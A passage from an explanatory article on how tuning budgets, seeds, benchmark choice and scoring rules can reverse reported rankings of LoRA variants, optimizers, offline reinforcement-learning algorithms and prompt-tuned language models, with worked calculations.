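| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics, 128 | LoRA, DoRA | +0.15 | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics, 128 | Init[AB], DoRA | +0.02 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, 8 | DoRA, MiLoRA | +0.07 | −0.35 | −0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, 32 | DoRA, Init[AB] | +0.24 | −0.67 | −0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, 128 | Init[AB], DoRA | +0.31 | −0.84 | −0.16 |
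| Llama-2-7B, code, 8 | LoRA, Init[AB] | +0.50 | −0.25 | +1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B, code, 32 | LoRA, DoRA | +0.25 | −0.35 | +0.65 |
| Llama-2-7B, code, 128 | Init[AB], DoRA | +0.13 | −0.23 | −0.05 |

Replacing only the winner's best configuration with its second-best reverses seven of the nine leads, and doing this for both methods reverses five. The average lead is 0.22 points, while the average drop from a method's best configuration to its second-best is 0.39 points.

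These swaps probably make the leads look more fragile than they are. The published scores are test scores, so the best configuration is the one that did best on the test, and the runner-up can never beat it. If the configurations were ranked on validation data instead, the average drop would be smaller. Neighbouring learning rates also differ by a factor of 1.8, so some of the drop comes from the coarse grid. Llama-2-7B has only one run per configuration.

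MiLoRA's lead on Qwen3-0.6B at rank 8 is the best supported of the nine. Five of its 36 configurations scored higher than any configuration of the other four methods. At rank 128, however, MiLoRA's best score was the lowest of the five methods. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 or less but led by 0.33 points at rank 256.

The runner-up can also be nearly equivalent to the best configuration. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA's best scores with batches of 16, 64 and 128 examples were 20.61%, 20.68% and 20.65%, at learning rates of 0.00011, 0.0002 and 0.00036. Raising the batch size and learning rate together hardly changed the score, so swapping between these configurations is a weak test of how much the result depends on tuning. With the learning rate fixed at 0.00002, PiSSA reached only 16.1% at the best of the three batch sizes.

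### Why the variants need different learning rates

Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. The argument is easiest to follow for ordinary gradient descent with one weight:

1. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately λθ²/2, where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature.
2. The slope is λθ. With a learning rate of η, one step changes θ to θ − ηλθ, or (1 − ηλ)θ.
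3. The distance shrinks only if η is below 2/λ. At η = 1/λ, a single step reaches the minimum.
4. With many weights, the direction of greatest curvature sets the limit. The best learning rate should therefore be roughly inversely proportional to the greatest curvature.

The greatest curvature of the loss is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and it depends on the starting values of A and B. If the correction were a single number, b × a, the curvature with respect to b would be proportional to a², so a larger starting value of a would increase the curvature. Lee and colleagues measured the curvature at the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B and compared it with the best learning rates.

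| Variant | Curvature relative to LoRA | Best learning rate relative to LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18 times lower |

The measurement predicts the right direction in every case, so it is a useful guide to where to search, but the proportions are less reliable. The best learning rate for Init[AB] is also uncertain. A change of just over 0.02 points would have moved it from 0.00011 to 0.00002, a tenth of LoRA's.

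The theory also has gaps. The derivation covers plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step. The measurements describe only the start of training, and curvature changes later. DoRA and LoFT can start from the same point as LoRA, so initial curvature cannot explain any difference in their best learning rates.

### An 11-point lead that shrank to one problem

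In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 variants on language and image tasks. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics at eight learning rates and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA scored 52.82%.

That 11-point lead disappeared at higher learning rates. At 0.0001, LoRA reached 75.51%. The only variant that scored higher was LoRA+, at 75.59%, which uses a higher learning rate for one of the two small matrices. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference is one problem. Throughout, He and colleagues used one random seed, which is far too few to distinguish such close scores.

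They attribute LoRA-GA's early advantage to its gradients, which are about 100 times as large as LoRA's at the start of training. Larger gradients help when the learning rate is low or there are few updates. With batches of 256 examples, and so fewer updates, LoRA's accuracy fell from 72.71% to 65.28%, while LoRA-GA's held up. LoRA-GA may therefore have a practical advantage in short training runs, even though its peak accuracy is no higher than LoRA's.

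At rank 128, the effect of replacing the best tuned model with the runner-up depends on which settings count as part of the method. He and colleagues tried six learning rates for LoRA-GA and for each of two versions of LoRA with different values of α.

| Method | Best GSM8K score | Second-best score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, α = 256 | 76.57% | 74.98% |
| LoRA, α = 16 | 76.12% | 73.01% |
| LoRA-GA | 75.82% | 75.74% |

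LoRA with α = 256 leads LoRA-GA by 0.75 points but trails by 0.76 if both use their second-best learning rate. If α is also treated as a hyperparameter, LoRA's runner-up is the α = 16 version, which scored 76.12%, and LoRA still leads by 0.38 points after the swap. But pooling the two versions gives LoRA 12 configurations and LoRA-GA only six, so the searches are no longer equal in size.

### How the search space reversed comparisons of SGD and Adam

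Optimizers present the same problem. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights against the gradient, and Heavy Ball adds momentum from earlier gradients. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients:

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Researchers usually treat ε as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is much larger than √v, the step is approximately (η/ε) × m, which is the Heavy Ball update with a learning rate proportional to η/ε.

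Suppose √v is 0.01 for one weight and 0.02 for another. With a tiny ε, Adam multiplies m by 100η for the first weight and 50η for the second. With ε = 10, the multipliers are 0.0999η and 0.0998η, which are almost equal. A search that includes large values of both ε and η should therefore find an Adam configuration about as good as the best Heavy Ball one, but keeping ε tiny excludes those configurations.

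Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) found in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that changing the hyperparameter search space could reverse published optimizer rankings. When they tuned all the relevant hyperparameters, Adam never did worse than SGD or Heavy Ball.

In a well-known image-classification experiment by Wilson and colleagues, Adam produced less accurate networks than SGD and Heavy Ball. The 2021 study of hyperparameter deception revisited this result by training the same type of network on CIFAR-10, with five runs per setting. Small values of Adam's ε gave the original ranking, but with much larger values Adam could match Heavy Ball.

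### Drawing a conclusion only when repeated searches agree

The same 2021 study proposed a defence against misleading searches. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Run a random search with K × R configurations for each method.
2. Divide the results at random into R groups of K.
3. Compare the methods within each group, as if it were the only search.
4. Conclude that A beats B only if A wins in every group.

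If two methods are equally good, A wins all five independent groups about 3% of the time. However, the rule is often inconclusive. Even if A truly wins 80% of searches of size K, it wins all five groups only 33% of the time. A more practical version draws many small subsamples from one long search and requires only a chosen share of them to agree. The study's experiments used 10,000 subsamples of 11 configurations each.

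Subsampling is a harsher test than a runner-up swap. If a search has 50 configurations and each subsample has 11, the best configuration is missing from 78% of the subsamples, and both the best and the runner-up are missing from about 60%. A win that depends on one exceptional configuration will therefore usually fail the test. A failure could also mean that the method needs more than 11 configurations to do well, which would not count against it in a runner-up swap.

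Neither test can correct a badly chosen search space. If every Adam configuration has a tiny ε, Heavy Ball may win in every subsample and also when the runners-up are compared. The 2021 study's formal guarantee covers only searches that draw from sufficiently similar distributions.

### Speedups over AdamW

Newer optimizers for language models have also lost much of their reported advantage after retuning. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, note that earlier papers claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay. They tuned each optimizer separately and compared them at the end of training.

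| Model size | Speedup of the best alternatives over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | about 1.4 times |
| 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1 times |

A speedup of 1.1 means that AdamW needs about 10% more training to reach the same loss. Such a small reduction in training steps may not shorten the training time, as with Muon in the comparison by Akhtar and colleagues. Wen and colleagues also found that which of two optimizers is ahead can change late in training, when the learning rate falls, so comparing them halfway through can be misleading.

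### Shared and separate selection

A method that works well under many configurations saves time, so ease of tuning can be an advantage even when peak scores are equal. Giving every method the same configuration might seem a fair way to measure ease of tuning.

Kumar (2026), in *When do complex-valued neural networks help?*, compared this approach with separate tuning. Complex-valued networks compute with numbers that have a real and an imaginary part, which suits radio signals because each sample has both a strength and a phase. Kumar trained complex and ordinary networks to recognize how a radio signal encodes data, using the same 16 configurations for both, and selected among them in two ways:

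- **Shared selection** picks one of the 16 configurations and compares all the networks under it.
- **Separate selection** compares each type of network under its own best configuration.

With shared selection, the complex network beat the best ordinary one by 22.94 points. With separate selection, it led by 2.46.

Suppose a complex network scores 60, 62 and 58% under three configurations, and an ordinary network scores 59.5, 35 and 57% under the same three. If the researcher picks the complex network's best configuration and uses it for both, the complex network leads by 62 − 35 = 27 points. If each network uses its own best configuration, the lead is 62 − 59.5 = 2.5 points.

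Kumar traced the large gap to a high learning rate. The first AdamW step left many units in the ordinary networks' final layers outputting zero and no longer learning. The complex network kept learning after the same step. A further experiment, which varied the learning rate and the activation function (the rule that determines each unit's output), showed that the learning rate was the main cause.

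Kumar regards both selection rules as legitimate, because one measures robustness to a shared setting and the other measures the best performance after tuning. But one shared configuration is weak evidence of robustness, because it shows only that the ordinary networks failed under that configuration. To measure how often they fail, a researcher needs the scores across the whole search.

For LoRA and PiSSA on Qwen3-0.6B, those scores are available at 13 learning rates. LoRA is within a point of its peak at five of them and PiSSA at four, so PiSSA's good range, though at lower rates, is no wider. Picking one of the 13 rates at random would give an average accuracy of 41.2% with PiSSA and 38.8% with LoRA. Without the three lowest rates, LoRA leads, with an average of 42.7% to PiSSA's 40.5%. Which method is easier to tune therefore depends on the search space, as peak scores can.

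Using one learning rate for several tasks can have a similar effect. He and colleagues tested the variants on the nine GLUE tasks and averaged the scores at each learning rate. The clearest win over plain LoRA in their study came from RaSA, a variant that shares part of its small matrices between layers, which reached 81.37% compared with LoRA's 79.66%.

More than half of RaSA's lead comes from WNLI, a very small task on which it scored 56.34%. Many runs that failed completely got the same score, so the RaSA model probably gave the same answer every time. Without WNLI, RaSA's lead falls from 1.71 to 0.87 points. If each method also uses its best learning rate for each of the remaining eight tasks, LoRA averages 85.06% and RaSA 84.86%.

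The order changes because LoRA did very well on some tasks at a learning rate of 0.0005, but its training failed on QQP, and the zero it scored there ruled out that rate when one rate was chosen for all tasks by average score. RaSA trained successfully on QQP at the same rate. This is a useful advantage for someone who wants a single learning rate for many tasks, but the scores give no reason to prefer RaSA if each task can be tuned separately. Both comparisons use a single seed and the best test result from ten passes through the training data, so the final difference of 0.2 points is too small to show that LoRA is better.

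## Offline policy learning: leaderboards from 160,000 trained policies

A policy is a rule that an agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In offline policy learning, researchers train the policy entirely on recorded behaviour, which is useful when trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The recordings can come from people, hand-written controllers or other trained policies. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, while offline reinforcement learning also uses recorded rewards to estimate which actions were better. Researchers score a trained policy by averaging its total reward over multiple episodes (complete attempts at the task).

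For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours. Half of the datasets cover continuous control, such as making a simulated robot walk, and the other half cover Atari games. They ran only five of the algorithms on the Atari datasets. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they tried about 200 configurations, using both random search and an adaptive method.

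### Two ways to summarize many datasets

Omi and colleagues put every dataset on a common scale, where 0 is the average result of acting at random and 1 is the average result in the recordings:

normalized score = (policy's reward − random reward) / (recorded reward − random reward)

A policy scores above 1 if it does better than the behaviour it learned from, which is easy when that behaviour is poor. One dataset records a barely trained policy trying to balance a pole on a cart. Three algorithms scored 11.13 on it, while ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time, scored 1.50. In an ordinary average over the 57 continuous-control datasets, this difference alone would put ACT 0.17 behind those three algorithms.

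To limit the influence of such outliers, Omi and colleagues used two measures recommended by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*:

- **Interquartile mean.** Sort the scores, drop the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. Higher is better.
- **Optimality gap.** Average the shortfall below 1, counting any score above 1 as no shortfall. Lower is better.

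The two measures can rank methods differently, as in this invented example:

| Method | Scores on four datasets | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

B has the better interquartile mean because that measure excludes B's failure on the first dataset, but A has the better optimality gap because the gap includes that failure.

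### IQL overtakes BCQ after tuning

BCQ and IQL are offline reinforcement-learning algorithms designed to avoid overestimating the value of actions missing from the recorded data. BCQ considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, and IQL avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. Omi and colleagues first ran the original code for each algorithm with published hyperparameters and three random seeds, and BCQ performed better across 49 datasets. When the researchers used their own tuned models, IQL performed better on both summary measures.

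The tuned models also used a different software library, so hyperparameters were not the only change. Omi and colleagues found that the original code for a third algorithm, CQL, performed about as well as their tuned version, but they do not report a separate check for IQL or BCQ.

The result also depends on the datasets. The 49 datasets exclude PointMaze, a group of eight navigation datasets on which BCQ did best of the ten algorithms. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, the tuned versions of BCQ and IQL both had an interquartile mean of 0.570. On three kitchen tasks, IQL scored 1.533 and BCQ scored 0.161.

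The size of the search can also change the ranking of methods. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, applied the expected-best calculation of Dodge and colleagues to published results for a simulated one-legged robot. With three policies to test, the expected reward of the best one was 2,179 for behaviour cloning (the simplest form of imitation) and 2,072 for CQL. With 30 policies, CQL reached 2,832. The published search had tried only three configurations of behaviour cloning, so nobody knows how much it would have improved with a larger search.

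### Good scores before a stable ranking

Omi and colleagues found that most of the improvement in the best score on the continuous-control datasets came within the first 25 to 50 configurations. Agreement with the ranking from the full search, measured by Kendall's tau, grew more slowly. For example, if two algorithms end with scores of 0.93 and 0.92, and each is within 0.02 of its final score after 50 configurations, either could be ahead at that point.

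Atari showed the opposite pattern. Agreement rose sharply in the first 10 to 25 configurations, while the best score kept improving throughout the search. One likely reason is that there were only five algorithms to rank and one, BCQ, was far behind. Its interquartile mean was 0.052, while those of the other four ranged from 0.840 to 0.986, so even a short search can place it last.

Neither curve shows that 200 configurations are enough, because the shorter searches are subsets of the full search and their rankings must match the full ranking once they include all the configurations. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 configurations as a practical compromise, but warn that continuous-control rankings can still change in larger searches.

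Even a search of that size may be unrealistic for a method meant to avoid trial and error. Scoring 200 configurations for 100 episodes each takes 20,000 episodes in the environment. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, point out that papers on offline methods often leave this use of the environment unreported. They propose reporting performance for a stated number of test episodes:

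1. Train a set of policies with randomly drawn configurations, and record many episode scores for each.
2. Draw eight of the policies and simulate a search that sees one episode score at a time. The search favours policies that look good or that it has rarely tried.
3. After each episode, record the true average score of the policy that currently looks best.
4. Repeat with other draws and average the results.

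Jackson and colleagues tested ten earlier algorithms on nine datasets this way, and none did consistently well on all of them. ReBRAC came first on five datasets for at least one number of episodes, and IQL on four.

The ranking can be stable when one method is clearly better. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this kind of analysis to compare a new method, LAVL, with the older HIQL on six datasets. LAVL was ahead at every budget up to 200 evaluations. For a different method, *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a success rate of 80% on a maze task after 35 evaluations and 84% after 200. A rival with a success rate of 82% would rank above it at 35 evaluations but below it at 200.

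### Differences among the good configurations

Omi and colleagues made two comparisons related to this question, though they did not replace each algorithm's best configuration with its runner-up. In the first, they compared seed noise with the variation between configurations for 731 algorithm-dataset pairs. They measured seed noise by training the configuration at the 95th percentile, about tenth place out of 200, with five seeds.

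Performance varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of the pairs, or 83% after Omi and colleagues removed outlying configurations. This matters to a researcher who tries only a few configurations, but it is weak evidence about the effect of replacing the best configuration with the runner-up, because the full range includes many configurations that barely work. Within the top quarter, about 50 configurations per pair, the variation was comparable to seed noise. This fits the quadratic account of Lourie and colleagues, in which many configurations lie near the optimum.

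The scores of the top 50 configurations vary about as much as retraining scores do, which suggests that some of the 50 really are better than others. If all 200 configurations were equally good, with normal noise of standard deviation s, the top 50 scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.49s, because taking the top quarter removes most of the range. The actual figure is about s. But retraining a configuration can change its score by as much as the typical difference between them, so a single run of each cannot rank them reliably. The adaptive part of the search may also have made the top quarter look more uniform, because it tries settings close to earlier successes.

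Good settings also partly carry over between datasets. For six of the algorithms, Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of configurations on each of a group of datasets and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter. On 25 datasets outside that group, these settings had an interquartile mean of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a software library's defaults and 0.93 for full tuning. Settings that are generally good can therefore still perform well below the best ones for a particular dataset.

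### Two leaderboards from different configurations

The second comparison comes closer to a runner-up swap. Omi and colleagues built two continuous-control leaderboards:

- **Top-quarter average.** For each algorithm and dataset, average the scores of the best quarter of configurations.
- **Retrained configuration.** For each algorithm and dataset, use the 95th-percentile configuration trained with five seeds.

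They then summarized each algorithm's scores across the datasets. The two leaderboards had nearly identical values, and Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.94 for the interquartile mean and 0.83 for the optimality gap. Tau is 1 minus twice the share of algorithm pairs that the two leaderboards rank in opposite order. These values are consistent with nine algorithms, which form 36 pairs, with one pair reversed for the interquartile mean and three for the optimality gap.

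This is good evidence that the overall ranking does not depend on which good configuration represents each algorithm. One leaderboard averages about 50 configurations and the other uses only one, so an algorithm that owed its place to a single exceptional configuration would probably rank differently on the two. Both also use lower-ranked configurations than a runner-up swap would. If scores are roughly normal, the top-quarter average is about the score of the twentieth-best configuration.

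Averaging over many datasets contributes to this stability. If luck changes each dataset's score independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of an ordinary average over 57 datasets is about 0.007, while a win on one dataset is still subject to the full 0.05.

Narrow leads can still reverse when the rankings agree well overall. Kendall's tau gives every pair the same weight, so a value of 0.94 is possible even if first and second place trade positions. The published scores for two groups of datasets show how much leads can differ in size:

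| Group of datasets | Higher score | Lower score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | ACT, 0.878 | IQL, 0.570 | 0.308 |
| MuJoCo (mostly walking and balancing) | ACT, 1.035 | BCP, 1.028 | 0.007 |

BCP is behaviour cloning on the better recordings only. Choosing a different good configuration is unlikely to erase a lead of 0.308. On the 28 MuJoCo datasets, however, the same chance variation of 0.05 per dataset would change an average by about 0.009, which is more than ACT's lead over BCP. IQL came first on this group, and seven algorithms behind it scored between 1.017 and 1.035, so their order means little.

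Neither leaderboard uses the highest-scoring configuration, so the comparison doesn't show how an algorithm's lead changes when its second-best configuration replaces its best.

### The choice of datasets

On all 57 continuous-control datasets, ACT came first on both summary measures. To see how often a smaller benchmark would have a different winner, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of each of four sizes:

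| Datasets in the subset | Draws in which another algorithm came first on both measures |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10%. Benchmarks of 10 to 20 datasets are common. The original paper on Decision Transformer, one of the ten algorithms, used 12 datasets for continuous control.

These percentages probably understate the risk for a new benchmark, because each subset comes from the same 57 datasets that determine the overall winner. With such a limited pool, an average over 20 datasets varies about 19% less than it would over 20 entirely new datasets of the same kind.

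A researcher could influence which method wins much more by choosing the datasets after seeing the results. Omi and colleagues searched their 8,000 subsets and found a subset of 12 datasets on which ACT won by a clear margin, one of 10 datasets on which Decision Transformer did, and another of 12 on which BCQ did. This is again selection from many noisy results, but of sets of tasks rather than configurations.

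Rankings also depended on who or what produced the recordings. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by five sources: people, scripted controllers, policies trained by reinforcement learning, planners combined with such policies, and imitations of earlier behaviour. Kendall's tau between the groups' rankings averaged 0.16 for the optimality gap and 0.17 for the interquartile mean. Random groups of the same sizes reached about 0.26, so small group size explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

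A tau of 0.17 means that about 41% of pairs are in a different order, compared with 3% for a tau of 0.94. Changing the datasets therefore had a much larger effect than switching from one set of good configurations to another. But the 0.94 comes from the full collection of datasets. A benchmark of only 12 would involve less averaging, so the choice of configuration would matter more.

The choice of tasks can also affect tuning. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments in which researchers tuned on some of six environments and then compared algorithms on all six. Conclusions varied noticeably less when they tuned on three environments than on two. With two environments, conclusions varied even more when they chose hyperparameters using three seeds instead of 100.

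### Selecting and scoring on the same episodes

Omi and colleagues scored the final version of every policy over 100 episodes and do not describe a second set of episodes for reporting results. The top-quarter average is therefore too high, because it uses the same scores that put each configuration in the top quarter.

For a policy that succeeds in 80% of episodes, the success rate over 100 episodes has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If 200 configurations were equally good, the best score would be about 11 points too high on average and the average of the top quarter about 5 points too high, so averaging the top quarter would remove more than half of the inflation. Seed noise would add to both errors.

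This inflation can change how the algorithms rank, because algorithms with more variable results gain more from it. Suppose two algorithms are equally good under every configuration, but the noise is 2 points for one and 6 for the other. The noisier one would lead the top-quarter leaderboard by about 5 points.

The retrained leaderboard largely avoids this problem because the new runs had no part in choosing the configuration. It may seem reassuring that the two leaderboards have nearly the same values, but two differences could be cancelling out. A rough calculation with normal scores shows how:

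1. Let the standard deviation within the top quarter equal the noise, s. The standard deviation across all configurations is then s / 0.49, or about 2s, and about three-quarters of the variance reflects real differences in quality.
2. The top-quarter average is 1.27 standard deviations above the overall mean, which is 2.6s.
3. The 95th-percentile configuration first scored 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.3s. After retraining, it keeps about three-quarters of that advantage on average, which is 2.5s.
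4. The true average quality of the top quarter is only about 2.0s above the mean.

The two leaderboards would therefore agree to within about 0.1s, even though the first overstates the quality of its configurations by about 0.6s. Real scores are not normally distributed, since many configurations fail completely, so the exact figures will differ.

Experiments in online reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by acting, show how misleading reused seeds can be. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) compared three tuning methods, each with a budget of ten full training runs. They tuned on one seed, then tested the chosen configurations on ten new seeds. Lower scores are better.

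| Tuning method | Acrobot, tuning seed | Acrobot, new seeds | Pendulum, tuning seed | Pendulum, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 70.6 | 341.3 | 111.5 | 150.5 |
| PB2 | 305.3 | 353.7 | 77.8 | 840.7 |
| Random search | 77.8 | 136.8 | 88.6 | 168.3 |

On Pendulum, the order of the three methods reversed. On Acrobot, DEHB was slightly ahead of random search on the tuning seed but far behind on the new ones. The results varied widely between repetitions, and the experiment compares tuning methods, not learning algorithms. Eimer and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep tuning seeds and test seeds separate, and that comparing one method's tuning scores with another's test scores is unfair.

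Agarwal and colleagues found a similar fault in a published comparison. CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, appeared to beat an older one called DER, but CURL's score came from a procedure that took a maximum over evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result. Omi and colleagues avoided this problem by always scoring the final version of each policy.

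Selecting a policy after very few episodes carries another risk. Jackson and colleagues found a group of policies with mediocre average scores but higher best-case scores than consistently better policies. After only one episode per policy, one of these could easily look best. As the simulated search tried more policies for the first time, it became more likely to select one of this group, so performance temporarily fell as the number of test episodes grew.

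For JumpStart, Omi and colleagues released every trained policy with its score and hyperparameters, so other researchers can check the effect of reused episodes without any new training. A runner-up swap for all ten algorithms on the 57 continuous-control datasets would involve 1,140 policies. Running each for 100 new episodes would remove the luck of the original episodes from the comparison, but not the luck in training. A claim about the configurations themselves would still require retraining the best configuration and the runner-up with new seeds.

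## Language-model scores: the choice of prompt, scoring rule and benchmark set

To score a trained language model, evaluators must word the prompt, decide whether to include worked examples, label the answer options, pick a rule for reading the answer, and choose which benchmarks to average. These choices can change the score without changing the model's weights, so they act as hyperparameters of the evaluation. Trying a different configuration requires new answers from the model but no retraining.

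### How SIREN scores a prompt search

Researchers often search for the prompt that suits a model best, much as they tune a learning rate. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* reports such searches for eleven open-weight models on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. The researchers used two tuners, random search and DSPy, which has the model write candidate instructions. Each search used 100 questions and between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes). Each random search produced a shortlist of ten prompts, and each DSPy search produced six. The researchers then scored the shortlisted prompts on at least 1,000 other questions.

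The quantity they ultimately care about is the expected score of the whole procedure:

θ(B) = E[score of the prompt returned by a search with budget B, on a new question]

θ(B) is the average score someone would get by repeating the search many times and using each returned prompt on new questions. The average is over the questions used in the search, the search's own randomness and the new question. It therefore describes a method together with its tuning procedure, rather than any single prompt.

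Estimating θ(B) directly would mean repeating the search. The proposed method, SIREN, instead keeps the finished shortlist fixed and reports a related quantity:

1. Divide the evaluation questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the shortlist on the first half. Call the score of prompt k sₖ, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax formula, wₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best prompt, and the main experiments set it to 1.
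4. Multiply each prompt's score on the second half by its weight, and add the results.
5. Do this for ten random splits and average.

The result is the expected score of someone who draws one prompt from the shortlist at random, using the weights as probabilities.

SIREN computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. Each question affects the estimate twice, through the scores on the second half and through the weights from the first half. The method calculates each question's total contribution, subtracts the average, multiplies each result by a random normal number and adds them up. The spread of 2,000 such sums gives the interval. For each question, the method uses the same random number across all models and budgets, so comparisons between models account for the noise the models share.

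The researchers used softmax weights instead of picking the best prompt in each split because the bootstrap's formula assumes gradual changes. Near a tie, a small change in the data can abruptly switch which prompt is picked. In simulations with two prompts, picking the best one gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With softmax weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

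### Winner-based scores and changed conclusions

The researchers compared several ways of reporting a search with a common reference, the value of the softmax rule over 100,000 random splits of the same recorded scores. The table shows how many percentage points three reported scores were above or below this reference, averaged over eleven models and four budgets.

| Subject and tuner | Best prompt, scored on the questions used to pick it | Best prompt, picked on one half and scored on the other | SIREN |
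|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The scores also differed in how often they agreed with the reference on whether the tuned system beats the default prompt. SIREN agreed in 167 of 176 cases. The best prompt's score, which is what prompt searches usually report, agreed in 109, so taking it at face value gives the wrong answer more than a third of the time.

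SIREN's closeness to the reference is not surprising, because both apply the same rule to the same scores, SIREN with ten splits and the reference with 100,000. Whether the other two columns show errors depends on what the softmax rule measures.

### Almost equal weights

At a temperature of 1, the weights hardly favour the better prompts. Two prompts that score 0.6 and 0.5 get weights in the ratio exp(0.1), or about 1.11, so the better one gets 52.5% of the weight. Suppose one prompt on a shortlist of ten scores 40% and the other nine score 30%. The best prompt gets 10.9% of the weight, and the softmax rule gives a score of 31.1%, compared with 31.0% for the plain average.

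When the scores are close together, the softmax rule gives prompt k among K prompts a weight of approximately (1 + sₖ − s̄)/K, where s̄ is the average score. The weighted score is then s̄ plus the variance of the scores. If their standard deviation is 5 points, or 0.05, the variance is 0.0025, so the rule adds only a quarter of a point to the shortlist average. A temperature of 0.01 would have given almost all the weight to the better of two prompts scoring 0.6 and 0.5.

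SIREN therefore measures something close to the shortlist average, while a user would deploy the best prompt. This difference can change whether tuning appears to help. For Phi-3.5 on Math, with random search and the smallest budget, the default prompt scored 19.2% and the softmax reference was 17.5%, so by that measure tuning appears to have made the model worse. But the best prompt scored 23.5% on held-out questions, 4.3 points above the default.

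The ranking of models can also change. On Math with DSPy and 1.5 million tokens, Llama 3.1 scored 25.1% and GLM-4 scored 25.5% under the softmax reference. With the best prompt for each model, scored on held-out questions, Llama 3.1 led with 27.4% to GLM-4's 24.8%.

The scores in the table's held-out column come from questions that weren't used to pick the prompt. They still averaged 1.04 points above the reference, compared with 1.85 for the best prompt scored on the questions used to pick it. More than half of the apparent inflation must therefore come from comparing a good prompt with a nearly random draw from the shortlist, rather than from reusing questions.

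The researchers give a similar account in an appendix, where they write that differences from the common reference can reflect the choice of reporting rule as well as estimation error. They also compare each method with its own target. Measured this way, the best prompt's score was only 0.22 points too high on average, and SIREN's average absolute error was 0.24 points. Both methods led to the right conclusion about tuning in 165 of 176 cases.

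The figure of 0.22 is probably too low. To get it, the researchers treated the recorded questions as the whole population, redrew questions from them, picked a winner each time and looked up its score in the full table. This method leaves out any luck already in that table. If all the prompts were equally good, with independent normal noise, it would capture only 1 − 1/√2, or 29%, of the inflation. The held-out scores were 0.81 points lower than the scores on reused questions, which suggests an upper limit, since part of that drop comes from choosing with half as many questions. The real inflation is therefore probably between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

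It would matter more if the searches differed in size. In the paper's simulation, where all candidates were equally good, one system's best score from 50 candidates beat another's best score from three in 94% of trials.

The researchers also tested how close the softmax rule comes to θ(B) by repeating a search ten times for Qwen3-8B on Law, using five sets of development questions. On new questions, the returned prompts averaged 35.2%, while the softmax rule gave 34.4%. For one of the ten searches, chosen in advance, the softmax rule was 0.47 points below the average returned prompt (95% interval −2.98 to +1.89). This interval is too wide to show whether the softmax rule comes within a point of θ(B).

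None of these comparisons replaces the best prompt with the runner-up, but the published averages limit how far the score could fall if they did. The runner-up must score at least as well as the average of the prompts below the winner. On the questions used to pick the winner, it can therefore be at most about 1.2 points behind on average for Law with DSPy, 1.7 for Math with DSPy, 2.1 for Law with random search and 3.4 for Math with random search.

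### Letters, digits and likelihoods

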